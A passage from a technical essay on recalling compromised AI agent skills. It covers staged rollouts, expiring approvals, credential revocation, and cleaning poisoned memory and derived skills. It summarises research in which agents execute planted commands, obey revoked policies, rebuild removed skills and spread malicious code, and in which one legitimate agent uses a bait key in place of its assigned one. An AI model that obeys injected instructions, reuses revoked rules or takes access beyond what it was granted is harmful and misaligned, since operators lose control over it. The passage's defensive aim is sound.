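Most of these flaws also aren't urgent. An agent's input could reach the vulnerable part of the outside software in only 47 of the 1,555 skills, or 3%. A registry that suspended all 1,555 would interrupt the other 1,508 for almost no benefit. The code that skill authors wrote themselves was more dangerous. The researchers confirmed 315 skills that passed text from the agent into a system command or ran it as code, and when they attacked 22 flaws of this kind in an isolated test, 21 attacks succeeded. Suspending those 315 skills until their authors repair the code is much easier to justify.

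The most efficient fix may be to change the host program. The researchers ran 200 flagged skills with a live agent and planted a hidden command in the material the agent was processing. The agent executed the command in 48.5% of the skills, but nearly always in its own shell, the program that runs typed commands, before the skill had started. The command reached a flaw in the skill itself in only 5.0% of the skills. The maker of the host program could block most of these attacks in one update by no longer passing skills' inputs through a shell, and skill authors would not have to change anything. The agent used gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the rates for current models may be quite different, but the shell would treat the same command in the same way.

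### The danger of a fast push

A maker that can repair every machine within an hour can also break them all just as quickly. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, which sells security software to large organisations, sent a small data file to its customers' Windows machines. The file made CrowdStrike's software try to read a twenty-first value where there were only twenty, which crashed Windows. Many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

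CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but enough to ground flights and close hospital clinics. The withdrawal protected machines that had not yet fetched the file, but did little for the rest because most of them crashed before they could fetch anything. Somebody had to start each of these in a restricted mode and delete the file by hand, often after typing in a long recovery key for an encrypted disk. CrowdStrike needed ten days to get 99% of its customers' Windows machines back online.

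Customers had been able to hold back new versions of CrowdStrike's program and test them first, but they had no such choice with the data files, which CrowdStrike classed as content and sent to everyone at once. One wrong sentence in a skill about which folder to clear could do as much damage as a programming error, because an agent acts on the text. It is still tempting to class skills as content, since a SKILL.md file is only text.

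### A staged rollout

In a staged rollout, an operator sends a change to a few machines, watches them, and continues only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the operator of the 10,000 agents has a repaired skill to distribute:

| Stage | Agents with the new version | Wait before the next stage | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 hour | Any agent fails to start, or three go silent |
| 2 | 1,000 | 3 hours | More than 0.5% fail, or agents complete clearly fewer tasks than before |
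| 3 | 10,000 | Watch for a day | The same, followed by a rollback |

An agent that doesn't report back has to count as a failure, because a crashed machine can't report that it crashed. The operator should pick the first hundred agents from those that have reported within the past hour, so that ordinary disconnections don't stop the rollout. This group should also include every operating system, model and kind of job in the fleet. Software should stop the rollout automatically, and a person should decide whether to restart it.

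If none of the first 100 agents to receive the new version fails, the operator can be 95% confident that it would break less than 3% of similar agents. A clean result from 1,000 agents lowers that limit to 0.3%. Neither result provides much evidence about a fault that appears only at the end of the month, when agents run the payroll.

A publisher of Claude Code plugins can stage releases by running a "latest" marketplace for volunteers and a "stable" one for everyone else. The plugin must have a different version number in each, or Claude Code treats the two copies as identical and skips the update. A recall can fail silently for the same reason. If a publisher repairs a plugin but leaves its declared version at 1.0.0, people who already have 1.0.0 keep the bad copy. A rollback also needs a new version number, even though it restores old text. Plugins that users add to their Claude accounts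 are harder to stage, because a new version from the source arrives automatically "with nothing to accept", as Anthropic puts it.

### When to skip stages

Waiting leaves most of the fleet on the bad version. In the plan above, 900 agents wait one hour and 9,000 wait four, which adds 36,900 agent-hours of exposure. Let *h* be the harm the bad version does per agent-hour, *q* the chance that the new version is badly broken, and *C* the cost of repairing one broken agent. If the first stage would catch the fault, staging saves an average of 9,900 × *q* × *C* in repairs but adds 36,900 × *h* in harm. The operator should skip the stages when *h* is more than about 0.27 × *q* × *C*.

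Suppose one emergency fix in 50 is badly broken and each broken agent costs $500 to repair. The threshold is then $2.68 of damage per agent-hour. A wrong refund rule that loses 50 cents an hour falls below it, so the fix can go out in stages. A skill that steals passwords and does $50 of damage an hour needs a faster fix, because the full staged plan would cost $1.8 million to avoid an expected loss of $99,000 from broken fixes.

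The operator can often avoid this choice by suspending the old skill on all 10,000 agents at once and then introducing the new one in stages, so that the delay interrupts work but doesn't allow more passwords to be stolen. This requires that the operator has already tested the host program's disabling function and that people can do without the skill for a few hours. Dependencies can prevent a skill from being disabled on its own. Claude Code does not disable a plugin while another enabled plugin needs it, but it gives the user a command that disables both.

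If the skill can't stop and the fix can't wait, the operator can shorten the first stage instead of dropping it. Trying the fix on 100 agents for ten minutes before sending it to the rest adds only 1,650 agent-hours of exposure. For the password thief, that exposure costs $82,500, slightly less than the $99,000 the trial saves if a bad fix causes visible failures within those ten minutes, as CrowdStrike's did. On these figures, sending an untried fix to everyone makes sense only when the old version does more than $60 of damage per agent-hour.

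## Limiting how long approvals and credentials last

To disable or replace a skill, an operator has to get a message to the machine where it runs. A lease, by contrast, is an approval that expires at a set time unless someone renews it, so an agent that receives no renewal eventually stops using the skill. The operator doesn't have to find the agent, and an attacker who blocks its connection can't stop the approval from expiring.

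### Who decides how old an approval may be

In *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* (1998), the cryptographer Ronald Rivest argued that certificates could do without revocation lists. He wrote that whoever relies on a certificate should decide how recent it must be, because they run the risk if it is wrong. An electronic badge-checker at the door of a sensitive room, for example, might require proof of employment no more than a day old, which a weekly revocation list can't provide. Rivest argued that the person at the door should supply the proof, most simply as a newly issued certificate. The company stops issuing new certificates to anyone it fires.

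Rivest also wanted each certificate to have a middle period, after the issuer's guarantee ended but before a final date. During that period the certificate would probably still be good, and a careful recipient could ask for a newer one while others accepted it for low-risk business. Nobody should accept it after the final date.

He handled stolen keys separately. The owner would sign a note declaring the key no longer valid, and a network of bureaus would issue "certificates of health" to keys for which they had received no such note. The bureaus would still have to collect these notes and act on them, so this part of the design moves revocation to the bureaus rather than eliminating it.

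McDaniel and Rubin (2001), in *A response to “can we eliminate certificate revocation lists?”*, replied that revocation lists are the most efficient method in some settings. For example, an office web server that checks the certificates of thousands of employees can download one list, so the employees don't have to fetch proofs. According to Li and Feigenbaum, in *Nonmonotonicity, User Interfaces, and Risk Assessment in Certificate Revocation*, McDaniel and Rubin also disputed who bears the risk. A shopper who sends a credit card number to a false site has limited liability, but the merchant may lose its reputation. Two other critics, Fox and LaMacchia, thought that in theory the certificate authority had the most to lose.

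Li and Feigenbaum answered that in any single fraud the customer, or the customer's insurer, loses most. They also argued that only the program checking a certificate can refuse it, which seems to me decisive regardless of who loses most. A merchant can recommend a limit, and an insurer can later demand proof that the customer kept to it, but neither is present when the browser decides whether to accept the certificate.

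Their rule for accepting a certificate is short. Suppose it is valid from *t*₁ to *t*₂ and the issuer last confirmed it at time *f*. A program that wants to use it at time *t* should accept it only if

*t*₁ ≤ *t* ≤ *t*₂ and *f* ≥ *t* − *d*,

where *d* is the greatest age the program will tolerate. A smaller *d* lowers the risk and increases the cost of fetching confirmations.

For skills, the employer whose machines run them should choose *d*, because it usually has the most to lose and its host programs can block skills from loading. It might accept a week-old approval for a skill that formats documents but require one less than an hour old for a skill that pays invoices. A registry that signs approvals only once a day could not support the second rule.

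### Web certificates get shorter lives

Certificate authorities and browser makers have since adopted part of Rivest's idea. In CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), 25 authorities and all four browser makers voted to shorten the maximum certificate lifetime in steps, while five authorities abstained and none voted against. The maximum fell from 398 days to 200 on 15 March 2026. According to DigiCert, it will fall to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and to 47 on 15 March 2029.

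The ballot's main argument is that a certificate records what was true on the day of issue and becomes less reliable as websites change hands. Revocation does not reliably correct this. A browser can enforce an expiry date without contacting anyone, and the CA/Browser Forum calls this method "incredibly reliable". Shorter lifetimes should also push site owners to automate renewal.

Even a 47-day certificate gives a thief a long time to use a stolen key. Since January 2026, Let's Encrypt has offered everyone certificates that last 160 hours, just over six days. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, presents them as a way to depend less on unreliable revocation. Site owners have to ask for them, and Let's Encrypt has no plan to make them the default, because many owners haven't fully automated renewal. The default is still 90 days but will drop to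 64 on 10 February 2027, according to Let's Encrypt's *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026). Let's Encrypt set the next reduction for 16 February 2028 in *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days*.

One participant in CA/Browser Forum's *Short-Lived Certificate Ballot*, a mailing-list discussion, objected that a special rule for short-lived certificates would create "an un-revocable class". If a thief takes the key on the first day, no one can revoke the certificate before it expires. That is acceptable on the web, where browsers miss many revocations anyway and a stolen key is better limited to six days than 90. It would be a poor choice for agents whose host programs can check a revocation list in a fraction of a second.

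Short lifetimes also leave less time to fix a failed renewal. *Let's Encrypt certificates drop to 64 days in February* (Heaton, 2026) reports a test of common renewal programs on real 64-day certificates. Recent versions got their renewal date from Let's Encrypt and renewed around day 42, three weeks before expiry. Some older installations of one program, acme.sh, would have renewed only after the certificate expired. Because these installations were considered automatic, their owners had little reason to check them.

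Let's Encrypt recommends renewing a certificate about two-thirds of the way through its life instead of after a fixed number of days. For a 160-hour certificate, that leaves 53 hours to notice and repair a failure. For a 24-hour lease, it would leave only eight hours, so if a renewal failed at 6 p.m., the agent would stop at 2 a.m. A host program that renews every four hours always has at least 20 hours left when a renewal first fails.

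### The Update Framework's expiring timestamp

An attacker who controls a machine's connection can offer it an outdated but correctly signed version with a known flaw (a rollback attack). The attacker can also keep sending the files the machine already has, so that it never detects a newer version (a freeze attack). The Update Framework, a 2009 design for secure software updates, defends against both. The Update Framework's *Security* states one of the design's principles: "Trust should expire if it is not renewed."

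The publisher signs three files. The first lists the hash and size of every approved item. The second, the snapshot, records the current version number of that list. The third, the timestamp, is tiny. It contains the hash of the snapshot and an expiry date, and an automated process signs a new one frequently. A machine looking for updates then does the following:

1. It downloads the timestamp and checks the signature.
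2. It rejects the timestamp if its version number is lower than the last one accepted, which defeats a rollback.
3. It rejects the timestamp if the expiry date has passed, which exposes a freeze.
4. It checks that the snapshot matches the timestamp, that the list matches the snapshot, and that the downloaded item matches the list.

If any check fails, the machine abandons the update and reports why.

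The key that signs the timestamp has to stay on a connected server, where a thief is more likely to reach it. The Update Framework rates the danger as minimal, because the publisher signs the list of approved items with other keys, which it can keep offline. A thief with only the timestamp key couldn't approve a malicious skill, but could presumably hold back a revocation by continuing to re-sign an old snapshot.

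This design would suit a skill registry well. One small timestamp would confirm the whole catalogue, and the registry would withdraw a skill by publishing a list without it. *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, a blog post from Sigstore, a project that signs open-source software, calls the constant re-signing by far the most controversial part of the framework because it addresses a narrow threat. That may be right for ordinary updates, but the threat isn't narrow in a recall, because an attacker who keeps a revocation from reaching an agent is carrying out a freeze attack.

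The framework protects downloads but does not affect software that is already running. It also lets each application decide what to do when a check fails. To make an approval work as a lease, the maker of a host program has to add a rule that stops the software when its approval expires.

### A lease for skills

With that rule, a host program runs a skill only while it holds a signed, unexpired approval for exactly the content on the disk. The procedure for a 24-hour lease could be:

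1. Before loading a skill, and every four hours while a session uses it, compute the hash of each file in the skill's folder.
2. Ask the approval service about those hashes. Ignore any answer with a bad signature or a lower version number than the last one accepted.
3. If the answer is "revoked", end the session at once.
4. If the answer is "approved", store it with an end time 24 hours after the service signed it.
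5. If no valid answer arrives, continue only while a stored approval for the same hashes is unexpired. Then stop and alert the operator.

As with revocation lists, the host program has to do all of this, not the model. A model can get the time only from its context, and a malicious skill can include a false statement that its approval runs until next year. The model also shouldn't be able to change the stored approvals, the key that verifies them or the machine's clock. Many agents can run any command their user can, so the checking program needs a separate account with rights that the agent lacks. It should also give the model the same copy of each file that it hashed. Otherwise a script could swap the file after the check but before the model reads it.

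A lease on a folder does not cover a web page that the skill links to, as AIR's skill showed. The approver can refuse skills that take instructions from outside pages, or save a copy of each page and approve that copy.

In the example fleet of 10,000 agents, the 500 that lose contact can now use the revoked skill for at most 24 hours each, or 12,000 agent-hours in total, compared with 84,000 without a lease. The 9,500 connected agents still add 19,000, because they don't learn of the revocation until their next four-hourly check. The lease therefore cuts the fleet's total from 103,000 agent-hours to at most 31,000.

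This result depends on step 3. If host programs let every approval last until it expired, as a strict reading of Rivest's guaranteed period would require, each agent would have 20 to 24 hours left at revocation. The fleet would accumulate about 220,000 agent-hours, more than twice as many as with no lease at all. A lease is a fallback for agents that a revocation can't reach, but a poor substitute for revocation in the rest of the fleet.

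For a fleet of *N* agents, of which a share *u* loses contact, with *T* hours between checks and a lease of *L* hours,

exposure ≤ *N*(1 − *u*)*T*/2 + *NuL*.

The formula no longer includes the time until the last agent returns. An operator rarely knows that time in advance, but can choose *L*.

A shorter lease lowers exposure further but makes the fleet more dependent on the approval service:

| Lease, renewed every four hours | Exposure of the 500, at most | Fleet total, at most | Work lost if the service fails for 30 hours |
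|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 2,000 agent-hours | 21,000 agent-hours | 280,000 agent-hours |
| 24 hours | 12,000 agent-hours | 31,000 agent-hours | 80,000 agent-hours |
| 3 days | 36,000 agent-hours | 55,000 agent-hours | none |

The four-hour lease has the same effect as failing closed at the next check. Under that policy, the fleet lost 40,000 agent-hours in a six-hour outage. It would lose none with a 24-hour lease, because every agent would have at least 20 hours left when the outage began. I would choose a lease somewhat longer than the longest outage the service has had.

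Leases also routinely interrupt legitimate work, because machines lose contact for innocent reasons far more often than anyone revokes a skill. If the same 500 agents dropped off the network for up to 14 days while the skill was sound, the 24-hour lease would still stop them, and the operator would lose about 73,000 agent-hours of work. Rivest's middle period helps by letting an agent whose last confirmation is more than four hours old continue low-risk work until the lease ends. A laptop on a research ship might get a two-week lease but no access to payments.

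### When everything expires at once

The best-known example of what can go wrong is from May 2019, when an expired certificate turned off nearly all Firefox extensions. The signatures on all of them depended on this one intermediate certificate, which expired early on 4 May UTC. Nobody had revoked anything, and the extensions were as safe as they had been the day before.

Saint-Andre and Miller (2019) report in *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* that Mozilla knew when the certificate would expire and had generated a replacement that it planned to deploy, but hadn't foreseen how the expiry would affect millions of users. Mooney, in *Add-ons Incident Retrospective Summary*, estimates that 40 to 50 percent of Firefox users had extensions.

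Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) explains that each copy of Firefox checked its extensions about once every 24 hours, at a time that varied between users, so some people had trouble immediately and others much later. If the checks were spread evenly, about half of the users were unaffected after 12 hours, and a quick repair could still spare them.

A lease system has the same weak point. If one certificate supports the key that signs every approval, its expiry invalidates all the approvals at once, even if each has its own end time. In the example fleet, stopping every agent for a full day would lose 240,000 agent-hours of work. The 24-hour lease prevents at least 72,000 agent-hours of exposure per recall, so if an hour of lost work did as much harm as an hour of exposure, one such day would cancel the benefit of three recalls.

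Operators can easily test for this failure by setting a spare machine's clock past each expiry date and checking what stops working. Host programs could also accept two signing keys whose certificates expire in different months, so that one forgotten renewal would cause an alert instead of an outage.

### Cutting off an agent's credentials

The lease works only if the host program checks it, and a malicious skill that has already run a program on the machine may have disabled that check. The operator still controls what the agent can do elsewhere, because company email, payment systems and databases accept requests only with valid credentials and can refuse the agent whenever it reaches them. This doesn't stop the agent from deleting local files or sending data to an attacker's server.

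Most services don't look up an account at every request. An agent typically holds an access token, a signed pass that works for about an hour, and a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) describes the resulting gap in Microsoft's identity system. After an administrator disables an account and revokes its refresh tokens, an access token that an attacker already holds can keep working for up to 90 minutes.

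Microsoft's remedy is continuous access evaluation. Services such as Exchange Online and Teams subscribe to important events, such as an administrator revoking an account's tokens. When an event arrives, the service rejects the account's existing token and tells the client program to get a new one, which the identity system refuses to issue. Microsoft warns that events may take up to 15 minutes to reach the service. The method also works only with client programs that can handle this kind of rejection.

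With these checks in place, Microsoft issues longer tokens. They last up to 28 hours instead of the default of one, which Microsoft says makes applications more stable without weakening security. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) accepts this reasoning only on the condition that all the applications involved support the checks. The difference is large for the 500 unreachable agents. If the operator disabled their accounts at the moment of revocation, they would keep their access for these times at most:

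| How access ends | Longest delay | Access left to the 500, at most |
|---|---|---|
| The service receives the event | 15 minutes | 125 agent-hours |
| An ordinary token expires | 90 minutes | 750 agent-hours |
| The event never arrives and a long token expires | 28 hours | 14,000 agent-hours |

Long-lived tokens have the same problem as a pure lease, because they are safe only if the revocation event reaches the application. An operator that isn't sure its applications will receive and act on these events would do better with one-hour tokens, which expire on time even when an event is lost.

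Many agents sign in with program accounts rather than user accounts, and program accounts have had weaker protection. Collab365's *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026) reports that Microsoft's checks can now cut off a program's account within minutes if an administrator disables or deletes it, or if Microsoft rates it high-risk. The checks apply to Microsoft Graph, the interface to a company's Microsoft 365 data. The program has to request the feature, and there are licence restrictions.

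An operator can also use credentials to act before it knows which agents are still running the skill. It can disable the account of every agent that the inventory lists as having a copy, then restore each account when the agent's host program confirms that the copy is gone. Agents that never report back stay locked out. Anyone holding keys that the skill has already stolen can still use them from another machine until the operator replaces them.

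### One identity per agent

A service can cut off one agent only if it can tell the agents apart. When 200 agents share one key, the operator has to stop all of them to stop one. If the service identifies agents by network address, blocking one may cut off everyone in the same office.

Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested cutting off individual agents in a small laboratory. A mock service held records that attacking agents were told to steal. A gateway in front of the service offered a fake key as bait, made to look like an accidental leak. When an agent used the key, the gateway blocked that agent for 15 minutes. In the experiments with several agents, each one had its own signed identity.

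In one run, three of the five attacking agents tried the decoy key. The gateway blocked them on first use, 39, 54 and 59 seconds after serving the key, and most of that delay was the time the agents took to try it. It then denied 58 later requests from them while the other agents kept their access. In a separate test on Google's cloud, an attacker with a valid token set off an alarm by logging in to a decoy. The gateway refused the attacker's next request for the records within 303 milliseconds, despite the valid token, because it also checked who was asking. A legitimate program completed all 100 of its requests in the same test.

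The study is weaker evidence that cut-offs prevent theft. In a controlled comparison, the attacking agent stole the records in all 20 sessions when the service leaked a real key. It stole none in the 20 sessions where Ghifiardi removed the leak, and still none in the 20 that added the bait and the cut-off. The cut-off did stop the attacker from making further requests in 19 of those last 20 sessions, which would matter if it had found another way in. In the run with the three captures, every attempt to export records went to an address that didn't exist, so the attackers would have failed even without the cut-off. All of the models were small, with at most 9.7 billion parameters, and a current commercial model might recognise the bait or find a real weakness first.

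In another run, the gateway also cut off a legitimate agent, which had the correct key in its instructions but found the bait and used that instead. Agents that try whatever looks useful break security teams' long-standing assumption that only an intruder touches a decoy. A 15-minute block is a sensible response to such an alarm, because a wrongly blocked agent is delayed only briefly while someone reads its log.

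## Clearing memory, derived skills and messages between agents

An agent can keep following a bad skill after an operator uninstalls it and restores the agent's accounts, because the agent has copied the instruction somewhere else. Suppose a skill for a customer-service agent wrongly allows refunds of up to $500 without approval. The agent reads the rule on Monday and saves a note about it. On Tuesday it writes itself a shortcut skill for quick refunds and tells the billing agent about the new limit. When the publisher revokes the original skill on Wednesday, the note, the shortcut skill and the message to the billing agent stay the same, and none has a name or hash that would match a revocation list.

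| Where the instruction is | How it got there | What clears it |
|---|---|---|
| The running context | The agent read the skill | Ending the session |
| A saved transcript or summary | The host program stored the conversation | Deleting it, or marking it so that no session resumes from it |
| A memory store | The agent saved a note | Filtering or rebuilding the store |
| A startup file or settings hook | The agent or a script edited the file | Restoring a reviewed version |
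| A skill the agent wrote | The agent generalised from what it had read | Quarantining that skill and anything made from it |
| Another agent's inbox or notes | The agent sent a message | Action by whoever runs the other agent |

### Ending sessions and checking startup files

Deleting the offending messages from a conversation is a poor substitute for ending it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that deletion doesn't undo the agent's changes to files or the requests it sent, and that the host program may later reload the deleted messages from its saved history. To save time, some servers that run models also keep their intermediate calculations for a conversation (the KV cache) and reuse them for the next message. If the server keeps the calculations for a deleted message, that message can still influence the model. Rebuilding the cache fixed every failure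 of this kind in the tests.

Starting a new session does not remove malicious standing instructions, which agents often load from a file called AGENTS.md, or malicious hooks in the agent's settings. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub. One, project-init, had a setup script that added a hook to Claude Code's settings. The hook downloaded and ran code from the attacker's server at the start of every later session, even if the user never used the skill again. Deleting the skill's folder would leave the hook in place.

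*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes malware from May 2026 that spread through about 323 JavaScript packages. It added hooks to the settings of coding agents and editors, then searched the disk for other projects where it could do the same. An operator therefore has to check the startup files and settings of every project on an affected machine, including projects that never contained an infected package.

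Waiting for an agent to forget doesn't work either. *Zombie Agents* (2026) tested three ordinary ways agents lose old text: cutting off the oldest part, summarising it, and retrieving only the most relevant memories. None reliably removed a malicious instruction. *MemSecBench* (2026) followed poisoned memories from the first write to later use and repair, and every combination of agent and model it tested was susceptible.

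### Memory stores that return revoked rules

A memory store is a database in which an agent saves facts and later searches for them by meaning. When a new fact replaces an old one, many stores keep the old fact and mark it invalid. This preserves the history, but the agent may still use the old fact unless a program checks the mark when the agent reads it. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested whether five widely used systems (Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee) make this check.

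The researchers wrote nine scenarios, most of which had an old company rule that permitted something harmful and a newer rule that forbade it. One old rule let a single reviewer approve a software release, and another let staff send personal data to outside vendors. The researchers put the old and new rules in the store, asked an ordinary question about the subject, and gave whatever the store returned to a model, which had to choose between a safe and an unsafe action. They ran each scenario ten times with each of nine models, for a total of 810 trials per system and setting.

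The systems failed in three ways:

- When the rules arrived as ordinary text, cognee, langmem and mem0 stored both and never marked the old one as revoked.
- Zep marked the old rule in six of the nine scenarios but did not pass the mark on to the application, so the application couldn't filter by it.
- Graphiti returned old rules that it had marked as revoked, and left it to the application to exclude them. So did mem0 once the researchers had turned off a filter that is normally on.

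On Graphiti and the altered mem0, the revoked rule came first in the search results in every scenario, ahead of its replacement. The researchers suggest that old rules tended to have more absolute wording, which a search by similarity favours. They then compared several defences on these two systems:

| Defence | Trials with an unsafe action |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Tell the model to ignore superseded facts | 37.2% |
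| Check the chosen action against current policy | 18.1% |
| Filter out revoked records before the model reads them | 0% |

Telling the model to ignore superseded facts had little effect because the model received only the text of the two rules, with no indication of which was superseded. The check on actions worked better, but the researchers had given it the text of the revoked rules, which a real deployment would not have. More capable models were not consistently safer. The rates ranged from 15% to 60%, and both extremes came from small, fast models.

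The 43.1% rate depends on the memory settings and scenarios tested, so it doesn't estimate how often agents in general obey revoked rules. Half of the trials used mem0 with its filter off, and with the filter on, the same data led to no unsafe actions. The rate also ranged from zero for deleting audit logs to 94.4% for sending out personal data. It was 12.9% in the five scenarios where the system prompt separately forbade the unsafe action, mostly because of one scenario about deleting backups. The zero in the last row is likely to hold more widely, because a model can't act on a rule it never receives.

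Filtering at retrieval is therefore the best first step for a memory store, provided the store has marked the right records. An operator can check the marking before an emergency by revoking a harmless test rule and asking the agent about it.

### When nothing marks the old rule

For stores without usable marks, Shen and colleagues built a guard that sits between the agent and its memory. It first removes records that the store has marked as revoked. It then withholds the older of any two records that contradict each other on the same subject. If it can't determine which is older, it keeps both and reports the conflict.

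The guard worked well on mem0 when the rules arrived as ordinary text. There were no unsafe actions in 810 trials with either setting of mem0's own filter, compared with 5 and 24 when the researchers filtered only by the store's marks. The guard did much worse on Zep, where unsafe actions fell only from 364 to 315. Zep splits one policy into several records and revokes some of them, and the guard caught four of the 14 revoked records that Zep returned. On cognee and Graphiti, results were slightly worse with the guard than with no defence.

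Across all the systems, when rules arrived as ordinary text, the guard also withheld 22 of 132 current records, or one in six. An earlier version treated the first search result as the newest. On a store that supplied no dates, it withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%. A guard that has to infer which rule is current can be worse than none, so a store should record dates and revocations when it saves each fact.

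### Decisions that outlast the rule

A filter removes the revoked rule but not what an agent has already concluded from it. Shen and colleagues tested this using runs on Graphiti in which an agent had acted on a revoked rule. They saved the agent's decision in the store, then gave related tasks to new agents with the filter still on. The first new agent acted unsafely in 71.6% of these runs, and the third in 83.1%. The filter let the saved decision through because the decision was a new record with no revocation mark.

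Those rates apply when an application deliberately writes each decision to the store. When the researchers used Graphiti's normal intake, it kept only 12% of the decisions and marked about half of those as superseded. The unsafe rate with the filter on was then 7.5% to 12.8%. An operator whose agents keep a journal of their decisions therefore has much more to clean up than one whose agents save only selected facts.

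A second agent is a weak safeguard if it uses the same store. In another test, one agent acted, a second independently worked out what the policy required, and a third planned the next request. When the first agent had chosen the unsafe action, the second chose it too in 341 of 354 runs (96.3%). This fell to 81.7% when the first agent did not save its decision. When the filter was applied to all three agents, none of them acted unsafely. It makes sense to put the filter in the store or in a shared gateway, because an operator who adds it to each agent separately will eventually miss one.

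The researchers also gave agents simulated tools to test whether they would carry out what they chose. Agents used a dangerous tool in 17.2% of runs. A rule that blocked risky shell commands did not change the rate, because the revoked policy encouraged other actions the rule did not cover. Filtering the memory cut the rate to 2.2%. After an agent had misused a tool and saved its decision, a second agent repeated the action in 42 of 62 runs without the filter and 13 of 62 with it. To stop these relapses, an operator has to find and revoke what agents wrote after reading the revoked policy.

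### Rebuilding a removed skill from leftovers

An agent may also be able to reassemble a removed skill from old files and transcripts. *OBLIVION* (Shan, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark that uses dummy data and simulated effects. In 88 attack cases, the skill was gone from the registry, but parts of it remained in archives, transcripts, tool descriptions or memory. The agent had ordinary tools for reading, searching and writing. An attack counted as successful only if it produced something usable, such as a helper file, a new registry entry or a simulated call to the skill. Without a defence, all 88 attacks succeeded.

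The researchers' defence has two parts. The first erases leftovers from the skill registry, memory, files, transcripts and tool descriptions in one coordinated operation. It also includes a placeholder for a sixth control, on the agent's behaviour. A separate program for each store finds the relevant material and prepares a deletion that it can still reverse. If any preparation fails, a coordinator cancels them all, so the operator doesn't mistake a half-finished cleanup for a complete one. Otherwise, each program carries out its deletion and writes a receipt to a log.

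The second part deals with material that the erasure missed. It labels any of this material the agent reads and copies the label to whatever the agent makes from it. If the agent summarises an old transcript of the refund skill, the summary gets the label too. The agent may read and discuss labelled text, but the defence checks the label when the agent tries to save the text as a permanent file, register it as a tool, store it in long-term memory, send it out or run it.

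With the full defence, 10 of the 88 attacks succeeded, or 11.4%. An earlier set of fixed rules had left 66, or 75%.

The 11.4% may overstate how well the defence would work in real use. The reported rates imply that it blocked about 13 of the benchmark's 160 cases and logged a warning in another 73. Shan and colleagues say that a logged step still goes ahead, and that a warning is not evidence of enforcement. The 13 blocks can't account for all 78 failed attacks. With the earlier rules, 13 blocks and nine warnings add up to the 22 failed attacks, so the benchmark apparently counts a logged attack as a failed one. If so, an operator would have to turn most of the warnings into blocks to get similar protection.

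That would interrupt more legitimate work. On 128 harmless tasks that resembled attempts to restore a skill, agents passed 84.4% without a defence, 74.2% with the standard defence and 18.8% with a more aggressive version, which blocked nearly 80% of the tasks.

Without a defence, the skill was restored in all 88 cases, but the researchers had designed each case so that the leftovers were sufficient to restore it. The result therefore shows that such reconstruction is possible but doesn't measure how often it happens in ordinary work. It is still a good reason to search archives and transcripts during a recall, and to keep agents from reading old material they don't need.

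### Skills that agents write themselves

Some agents turn records of past tasks into reusable skills. In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) put poisoned records into the history of such an agent and tested it on 25 tasks. Skills derived from those records triggered a policy violation in ten tasks. After the researchers deleted the records, the skills still did so in eight, hence the paper's figure of 80% persistence. The deletion did not change the skill library, so even the drop from ten to eight may be chance variation in which skills the agent selected.

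The percentage is rough. All the tests used one model, and a task counted as a violation if an automatic check flagged the selected skill as harmful. Nobody ran the skills against a real service. The mechanism is more believable than the percentage, since deleting a record from one store would not be expected to delete a skill from another.

Searching for suspicious text would miss most skills derived from poisoned records. A model acting as a safety judge flagged 98.5% of the poisoned records but only 11.4% of the skills the agent had derived from them, because the agent had rewritten the content in neutral language. The practical remedy is to store a list of source records with every derived skill or note, so that an operator who revokes a record can find everything made from it.

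Those lists are more useful if each derived item draws on only a few records. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment on ten long conversations in which researchers deleted 1% of the messages and every memory derived from them. This erased 73.0% of the agent's derived memories when it had summarised whole sessions, but 3.8% when it had summarised four messages at a time. An operator can make a future recall much less destructive by having agents summarise a few messages at a time.

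Copying can continue after the original is gone. In *EVOMAL*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents that write small programs, keep them in a library and imitate them in later tasks. The researchers also call these programs skills, although they are code rather than folders of instructions. They planted eight malicious skills in a library and gave agents 153 programming tasks. Depending on the model, the agents wrote and stored a new malicious skill in 20.3% to 41.8% of the tasks.

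The researchers then withdrew the eight planted skills and ran five more rounds, each time replacing half of the library with new entries. The infection died out almost at once with DeepSeek-V4 and MiniMax, fell by half with GPT-OSS, and stayed about level with Devstral. It grew slightly with Gemma4, to 29.4% of tasks. It roughly doubled with Qwen3, to 68%, although the agent had written every malicious skill left in the library.

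These results depend on how often later tasks retrieved the skills a model wrote, not on how readily the model copied. DeepSeek-V4 had copied the planted skills more often than any other model in the first experiment, but the skills it wrote were so specialised that later tasks never retrieved one in 765 opportunities. Qwen3 wrote general-purpose helpers that were often retrieved in unrelated tasks, where they served as examples for new skills.

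### The reproduction threshold

Wu and colleagues describe this spread with the mathematics used for epidemics. Take one infected skill in the library. During a round of tasks, agents retrieve it *q* times on average. Each retrieval leads an agent to write an infected copy with probability *c*. A share *φ* of those copies survives in the library until the next round. The average number of new infected skills from each existing one is therefore

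*ρ* = *c* · *q* · *φ*.

If a library starts with *Z*₀ infected skills, the expected number after *t* rounds is *Z*₀*ρ*ᵗ, which grows when *ρ* is above 1 and shrinks towards zero when *ρ* is below 1.

Suppose agents retrieve each infected skill five times a round and copy it 40% of the time, and 70% of the copies survive. Then *ρ* = 0.4 × 5 × 0.7 = 1.4, and ten infected skills become about 54 after five rounds. If the operator changes the search so that agents retrieve each infected skill twice a round, *ρ* falls to 0.56. The expected number after five rounds is about 0.55, so the infection is probably gone.

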